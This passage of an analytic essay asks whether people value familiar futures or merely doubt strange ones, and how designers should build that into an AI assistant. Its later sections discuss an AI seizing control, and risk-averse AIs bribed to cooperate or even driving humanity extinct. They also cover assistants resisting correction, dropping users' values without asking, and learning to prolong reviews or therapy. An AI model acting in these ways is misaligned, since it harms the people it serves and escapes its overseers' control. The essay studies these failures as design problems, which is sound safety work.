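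People from countries with strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu or similar traditions chose lower amounts for themselves. The median lifespan they chose with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. Hornsey and colleagues don't think this comes from a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, partly because participants entered their own figures for IQ and lifespan.

These results are evidence against assuming, as some designers do, that people want as much as possible of every good thing. But people can want moderation without disliking the unfamiliar. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone might choose 75 because they want to be able to grieve, and still be glad to live in a world unlike any that exists. Such a preference fits the formulas for balanced goods better than the distance penalty.

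The lifespan question comes closer to testing the two accounts, because the pill removes the worry about being old and frail. It raised the median answer by 30 years, so people's reluctance to live longer was partly instrumental. The remaining reluctance is ambiguous, because the pill didn't guarantee that friends would live as long or that life would stay interesting, and people may have doubted both.

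Answers about very long lives also varied more between the two studies. With the pill, the median in Peru rose from 150 years in the first study to 500 in the second, while in China it fell from 199.5 to 120. Without the pill, Peru's median went from 85 to 88.5 and China's stayed at 90. The two studies had different participants, and a median can jump when answers are split between ordinary lifespans and "forever". Still, we would expect this variation if people's judgements become less reliable far from experience.

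### Leaving the experience machine

Option X closely resembles the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. The machine can give people any experiences they want, and while inside they believe everything is real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, which would suggest that they value contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused in one study and 71% in another.

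People may instead refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the story. Participants imagined learning that their whole life had taken place inside a machine, and had to decide whether to unplug. Each of three versions was given to 24 students. In one, their real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The third gave no details about life outside.

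De Brigard concluded that people tend to favour their current state, so refusals to plug in aren't evidence that they value reality. The samples were small, but the design is clever because the familiar life is no longer the real one, which separates a preference for reality from a preference for the familiar. It doesn't show why people prefer the familiar, since leaving a life they know would be a loss on the value account and a gamble on the humility account. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) mentions both status quo bias and risk aversion as possible influences on people's choices.

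Later experiments changed the story in other ways. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the influence of the status quo and other distractions. According to his summary in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), cutting irrelevant details from Nozick's story lowered the share of participants who rejected the machine by 16 percentage points. Having participants choose for a stranger lowered it by another 12, and neutralizing the status quo by 12 more. Together, these changes would turn an 84% majority against the machine into a minority of about 44%.

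People may also have refused because they didn't want to lose their families and friends. Weijers tested this with two new surveys of Americans recruited online. In the first, 140 participants imagined that they had already tried a machine and found life inside vastly more enjoyable. They could have a permanent place in it, but would never again meet a real person. Weijers told them to assume that the machine always worked and to consider only what was best for themselves. Of these, 42% said they should accept. A second group of 101 read the same story with the added detail that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

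Weijers takes this as evidence that existing relationships account for much of the value people see in reality. That would support the attachment version of the value account and count against a simple dislike of strangeness, since the machine is equally strange in both stories. But without family or friends, life outside would also be unfamiliar, so a preference for the familiar no longer favoured staying out. The addition also gave people a reason to think the machine is good, since everyone they trust had chosen it. A follow-up could have family and friends move somewhere else instead, which would remove the relationships without suggesting that the machine is good.

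### If it were certain to go well

The most informative question for a resident who rejects X is probably a hypothetical form of Beckstein's test: "Would you still object if you were certain that it would go well?" The resident should answer no if the humility account is right, whereas X would still lose by 5 to 8 on the value account.

A resident may take "go well" to mean they would end up happy with everything, including the strangeness. Someone who cares a great deal about familiarity could then truthfully answer that they wouldn't object. It would be better to guarantee specific things, such as health, company and enjoyment, and add that life would still feel very strange.

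People also find it difficult to accept a guarantee, even an imaginary one. In the study where 84% refused to plug in, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused seemed to ignore some of the conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. That leaves about 55% of all participants who clearly refused on the stated terms. In a different study, such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the other participants who did.

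Even a little remaining doubt can change the answer. Suppose a resident has no objection to strangeness and thinks X would be worth 30 if it worked and −250 if it failed. The assistant tells her that success is certain, but she privately keeps an 8% chance of failure:

0.92 × 30 − 0.08 × 250 = 7.6

This is less than the 10 units she expects from F, so she still objects. The assistant would wrongly conclude that she values familiarity for its own sake.

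Her sincere answer might also be wrong. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. A resident might expect to miss ordinary life for decades but stop missing it within a year. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Residents have so little experience of X that they may partly make up their answers on the spot.

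The question also fails to detect weaker forms of the value account. If X were certain to work, Ben would gain 7.5 units, so neither he nor Ann would object. The assistant could instead ask each of them how likely success would have to be for them to accept X. If success has probability P, X is worth 30P − 10(1 − P) to Ann and 7.5P − 40(1 − P) to Ben. Ann would accept if P were above 25%, while Ben would need more than about 84%. Their answers would distinguish them, unlike their reactions to the pilot project, because both would be reasoning from the same probabilities instead of their own.

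This works only if residents accept the stated figures. The assistant has no record to back up the figures for X, so residents may substitute their own doubts without saying so. The assistant could start with smaller changes for which it has reliable figures, such as a week in the simulations, and check whether a resident demands more as the plan gets stranger while the odds and promised benefits stay the same. That would be decent evidence that the resident dislikes strangeness, though the assistant would still have to extend the pattern to X.

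### Whether an evolved aversion deserves weight

Even if these tests show that people dislike unfamiliar futures for their own sake, some philosophers would still ask whether that dislike should count. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the general form of the argument with a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

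*Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat values in the same way. They claim that natural selection shaped some of our values, and that it favours whatever helps people reproduce, whether or not it is good. Some of these arguments target all moral values, while others target specific ones, such as egoism or the desire for retribution. A dislike of the unfamiliar is a plausible target. Ancestors who kept to known foods and paths may have left more descendants, and selection would then have made people wary of new things even if a new life would have been better for them.

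The argument affects the two accounts differently. On the humility account, the dislike matters only as a warning. An instinct that developed around poisonous plants may be a poor guide to simulations, just as a taste for sugar is a poor guide to diet in a rich country. But even if the assistant ignored the instinct, its score for X would be just as noisy, so it would still have reason to be cautious.

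On the value account, much depends on what the designers want the assistant to serve. If its job is to give residents what they want, the origin of their wants is irrelevant unless learning about it changes their minds. If its job is to do what is actually good, a debunked dislike might deserve little weight or none. Suppose the assistant gives the dislike a weight of w:

U(F) = 10 − 2w

U(X) = 30 − 25w

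F is the better choice only if w is above about 0.87. An assistant that thought there was even a 15% chance that the dislike deserved no weight would therefore adopt X.

That relies heavily on a controversial argument. Parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary history, but hardly anyone thinks an assistant should ignore it for that reason. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because such arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. Residents who refuse X because it would break up their families can give the same reply, and it seems stronger for them than for residents who just find X strange.

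Dale and Saad also warn that an AI system might change its values in response to such an argument whether or not it is sound. An assistant that had correctly learned how much residents dislike unfamiliar futures could read about evolution, decide the dislike was a leftover instinct, and stop taking it into account without asking them.

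## Which account to build into an AI system

Designers may have to choose an account before they know which one is right, since residents' choices and answers can fail to settle the question. They can still work out how much harm choosing the wrong one would do in each case.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the city has measured both plans many times and the scores are accurate. Option F delivers 10 units and Option X delivers 30, not counting any dislike of strangeness. An assistant built on the value account still keeps F, while one built on the humility account adopts X because the evidence is now strong enough that caution is no longer needed. The table shows how much the residents lose under each choice, depending on whether their dislike of strangeness was a value or a response to uncertainty.

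| What the dislike was | Worth of F | Worth of X | Loss from keeping F | Loss from adopting X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only doubt | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A value, with a penalty of 25 on X | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| A value, with a penalty of 1,000 on X | 8 | −970 | 0 | 978 |

With the penalty of 25, wrongly building in the value account loses 20 units and wrongly building in the humility account loses 3. If p is the probability that people value familiarity, the expected losses are 20(1 − p) for the value account and 3p for the humility account, so designers should prefer the humility account unless p is at least 87%.

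That conclusion depends heavily on the number 25, which was chosen to put X just behind F. At even odds, the two mistakes are equally bad when the penalty is 42. With a penalty of 1,000, the humble assistant's mistake is about 49 times as bad as the other. A penalty that large isn't absurd, since some residents may feel that no amount of comfort could make up for losing their households.

But designers can't avoid risk just by assuming a huge penalty. Suppose another plan would end most disease, scores 500, and is as strange as X. An assistant with a penalty of 25 would adopt it. An assistant with a penalty of 1,000 would keep F, and if the dislike only reflected doubt, the residents would lose 490 units.

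The scores could also be wrong. Suppose all the panels overlooked the same problem and X is really worth −250. A humble assistant that relies on the scores adopts X and leaves the residents 260 units worse off than under F. The assistant with the unfamiliarity penalty keeps F, even without detecting the error. Designers who saw more than about a 7% chance of such a disaster might therefore install the penalty even if they were sure that nobody minds strangeness. The penalty is fairly poor protection, though, because a shared error that pushed X's score above 33 would lead the assistant to adopt X despite the 25-unit penalty.

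### Mistakes that can't be undone

So far, both mistakes last equally long. Suppose instead that the figures are units per year, that the city is planning for 50 years, and that designers discover any mistake after five. If the assistant wrongly kept F, the city can still switch to X after losing 5 × 20 = 100 units. If it wrongly adopted X and nobody can put the households back together, the city loses 50 × 3 = 150 units. Designers should now prefer the value account once they think it is at least 40% likely to be right, down from 87%.

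This reasoning favours keeping F only if the city can switch later. Delay also does permanent harm if the strange plan would cure diseases, since people who die in the meantime don't benefit from a later change of policy. An assistant that keeps F for its own sake may resist correction by its designers, just as it may try to stop residents from changing their minds. If it succeeded for the full 50 years, the loss from its mistake would be 1,000 units and the threshold would return to 87%.

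### An assistant that gives weight to both accounts

One compromise is to give each account a probability and have the assistant maximize the probability-weighted average value. If the scores are accurate, this multiplies the unfamiliarity penalties by p, the probability that the value account is right, much as doubt about an evolved dislike scaled them down earlier. The assistant therefore again adopts X unless p is at least 87%. The comparison of losses gave the same threshold because maximizing average value and minimizing average loss always lead to the same choice. If the penalty on X is K, the threshold is 20/(K − 2).

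| Penalty on X if people value familiarity | Probability of the value account needed to keep F |
|---|---|
| 25 | 87% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

This calculation depends only on the product of probability and penalty, but designers' estimates of the penalty can be much further off than their estimates of the probability. Designers who start with a probability of 50% can at most double it, whereas two reasonable people might disagree about the penalty by a factor of 40. Demski worried that other hypotheses could outvote a correct one. Here, a hypothesis that is almost certainly false can determine the result on its own if its penalty is large enough.

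Designers who are unsure about the penalty have the same problem. Suppose the value account has a 50% chance of being right, and if it is, the penalty has a 98% chance of being 25 and a 2% chance of being 1,000. The average penalty under that account is 44.5, so X is worth 30 − (0.5 × 44.5) = 7.75, which is less than F's 9. The assistant keeps F because of a penalty of 1,000 that it considers 1% likely overall.

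The accounts also need a common unit. Multiplying every utility in a value hypothesis by 100 doesn't change what an agent certain of that hypothesis would choose. On the value account, F would be worth 800 and X 500, so the agent would still choose F. But in the mixture, the same change lowers the threshold from 87% to about 6%.

A designer could avoid choosing a unit by rescaling each account so that the gap between its best and worst plans is 1. With only two plans, the assistant would then follow whichever account was more probable. This would discard the most important information, because the assistant would treat a penalty of 25 like a penalty of 1,000.

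The running example offers a better solution, because both accounts agree about everything except unfamiliarity. Designers can measure the penalty in ordinary goods, for instance by asking how much extra rent residents would pay to avoid a week in the simulations. This gives a sensible unit for small changes, but the assistant still wouldn't know how quickly the penalty grows between a week in the simulations and the end of ordinary life. Penalties of 25 and 1,000 could both fit the same answers about a week.

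One advantage of the mixed assistant is that it looks for plans that are acceptable on both accounts. Suppose each account has a probability of 50% and the penalty is 1,000, so that F is worth 9 and X is worth −470. A plan that opened the simulations to volunteers and left everyone else's household alone might be worth 20 on the humility account and 7 on the value account. Its average would be 13.5, so the assistant would choose it over both F and X.

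The mixed assistant also has a reason to find out which account is right. If it knew, it would choose X when the dislike was only doubt and F when the dislike was a value, and would average 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 8 = 19 units. Without knowing, it gets 9 from F, so knowing is worth up to 10 units. With the penalty of 25, it would get 17.5 from X without knowing, so knowing would be worth at most 1.5. The assistant should therefore spend more on asking residents when the possible penalty is large.

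### When caution becomes an end in itself

Giving even a little weight to caution for its own sake can do harm, because a small error in an agent's goals can cause a large error in its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues show this with the story of Alice and her vegetables and with a simple three-state example.

In the *common state*, the agent earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point at every step. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the *terminal goal*, where it earns a large reward before returning to the common state.

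With a reward of 100 and a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible result. The worst is −1 a step, which the agent earns if it goes to the instrumental goal and stays there.

Now suppose the designers slightly confuse means with ends. Reaching the instrumental goal is excellent news, because the reward of 100 is one step away. Measured by the future rewards it leads to, it is worth about 97 points more than the common state, and the terminal goal is worth about 99 more. If the agent's reward function gives 5% weight to these figures and 95% to the true rewards, the reward for the instrumental goal becomes

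0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9

The agent can now collect 3.9 points a step by staying where it is. If it moves on, it gets almost 100 points but then has to wait about 100 steps for another chance, so it averages about 1 point a step. It therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst available policy by the true rewards. In this example, a weight of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

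Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any confusion, however slight, if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. This requires a setting where the agent can easily repeat the means but rarely reaches the end.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion even if everyone writes down the goals correctly. The usual model of how people choose between clips leaves out what they expect to happen afterwards, so it would misinterpret Ann's fear of where the simulations lead. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and one ends at the instrumental goal while the other ends in the common state. People prefer the first because it leads to the reward of 100, but the model assigns reward to the instrumental goal itself.

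With unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the expected future reward, apart from a constant. In the numerical example, the agent would learn a reward of about 97 for the instrumental goal, whose true reward is −1. With longer clips, the agent learns a mixture of true reward and expected future reward, which reduces the confusion but may not eliminate enough of it.

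Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which an agent was trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The reward function gave the agent credit for climbing, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never completed the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. An AI that had learned to value the short exercises might repeat them indefinitely, particularly because a cured patient would stop coming.

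The result also applies fairly well to cautious *activities*. Suppose every hundred months or so, somebody proposes a reform worth 100 units, and the assistant has to spend a month reviewing it, which loses 1 unit. People who rate the assistant's work will prefer to see it start a review, because reviews lead to good reforms. If it learns to value reviewing for its own sake, even slightly, it has a reason to make the review last forever. The same could happen with consulting residents, running pilot projects or asking permission.

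It carries over less well to a preference for familiar *outcomes*. X is supposed to last, so the assistant could collect its benefits every year, whereas the agent in the three-state example has to leave the terminal goal at once. If the assistant learned a bonus of 2 units a year for keeping F, X would still score higher, by 30 to 12. Only a bonus above 20 would change the choice. Keeping F would then mean losing 20 units a year, a serious loss but far from the worst possible result, since life under F is reasonably good.

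Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. The practical lesson is fairly narrow. Designers who want an agent to check and ask before acting should be wary of rewarding the checking and asking directly.

### Caution that makes no claim about people

Designers could also make an AI system cautious without claiming that people value caution. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, whatever other goals they turn out to have. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

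The proposal is meant for AI systems that turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize control, and an extreme outcome of that kind would probably be very bad for people. If it cares about resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of success, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. The proposal gives it a different utility function for its wealth *w* in dollars:

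u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This can never exceed 1, however rich the system becomes. An even chance of owning the universe is therefore worth about 0.5. Suppose that developers offer *x* dollars for cooperation and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough, which is about 10 cents a day when spread over time. The exponential formula also produced the smooth worst-case rule earlier, but here it applies to the system's own wealth rather than to hypotheses about what people value.

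This caution comes from a fixed attitude to risk, but it still depends on probabilities, much as it does in the humility account. If the system were 99% sure that a takeover would succeed and 51% sure of being paid for cooperating, no payment would be large enough to make it cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this limit and expects the method to work mainly on systems that are not yet so powerful. More risk aversion isn't always better. A system far more averse to risk would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

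The most important objection for the city is to a system that cares about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such a system might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people a great deal but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse fates.

Payment weakens this motive, because the system could spend its earnings on making a catastrophe slightly less bad. If it were 50% sure it could do this, it would accept roughly a doubling of the risk, and at 90% it would accept a tenfold increase. But an instruction could easily multiply a tiny original risk by a thousand. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare. It favors combining risk aversion of this kind with following instructions within set limits.

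A takeover could also appeal to a risk-averse system because it would make the future more predictable. According to the proposal, slightly higher payments would outweigh this motive. A clever system might also decide that its own risk aversion was silly, since hardly anyone would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. But its preferences are consistent, and nobody could exploit them through a series of trades that left it worse off. Offering it many gambles wouldn't change its choices either, because a system with this utility function that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them all together.

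It is less clear that training would produce the intended preferences. Developers can offer a system small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments, language models trained at low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse when the imaginary stakes were astronomical. That is encouraging, but responding to an imaginary chance of takeover is very different from having a real one.

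For the city, this approach is attractive mainly because it keeps the assistant's caution separate from its beliefs about residents. If designers install an unfamiliarity penalty as insurance but describe it as something residents value, the assistant will keep defending that value after residents say they don't hold it. A disposition that concerns only the assistant's own resources gives it no such reason to oppose X, though it also doesn't help the assistant decide whether X would be good for anyone.

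### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic describes its constitution for the Claude models as a foundational document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company uses the constitution in training.

The version published in January 2026 bases some of Claude's caution on limited knowledge. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or see the wider situation, so it should be unusually careful when the stakes are high. This is the humility account applied to everyday work, and better information would make the extra care unnecessary.

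The constitution treats human oversight differently. It makes being broadly safe Claude's first priority, so that people can oversee AI during a critical period of its development (Fortune, 2026). This priority is meant to apply even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. The reason is still doubt, but it is the developers' doubt about whether training has given Claude the right values, and Claude can't remove that doubt by becoming more certain. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, at least in principle, because the people who oversee the model decide when to relax the priority.

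The Model Spec, OpenAI's set of guidelines, also contains both kinds of caution. One version (OpenAI, 2025) warned that a model may misunderstand what a user wants, or may understand the task but carry it out badly. To reduce the risk of such errors, it told models to ask clarifying questions, express uncertainty and control side effects.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Those situations include unfamiliar ones, where a model's estimates of what people want are likely to be least reliable. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the updated spec has a new section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

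The new version also lets a model consider how a user would respond to better information and help the user reflect. But the model shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's eventual view "as a decision the user has already made", or privately decide "what future society should choose." Under this rule, the assistant couldn't adopt X because it expected the residents to approve later, even if its forecast were correct. It would have to tell them what it expected and let them decide. This also removes much of the motive to change people's minds discussed earlier, since predicting a change of mind no longer gives the assistant permission to act.

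Mowshowitz notes, with some regret, that the revision lets users override the control of side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority. So if the residents wanted a drastic change and accepted its side effects, they could tell the assistant not to hold back because of them. A fixed unfamiliarity penalty wouldn't allow this.

These passages restrict what a model may do on its own authority, and mostly leave it to people to decide how much the world should change. None of them depends on people disliking strange futures for their own sake. It seems better to build fixed caution into these restrictions than into the assistant's picture of what residents value. If residents can reject the assistant's advice, its mistake about their values may lead to some bad advice and a few wasted meetings, instead of the loss of 978 units.

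The assistant still needs an account of the dislike to give good advice, because it decides which plans to draft and how to describe them. It may never tell the residents about a plan they would have liked if it wrongly assumes a penalty of 1,000, and it may keep sending them versions of X if it wrongly assumes there is no penalty.
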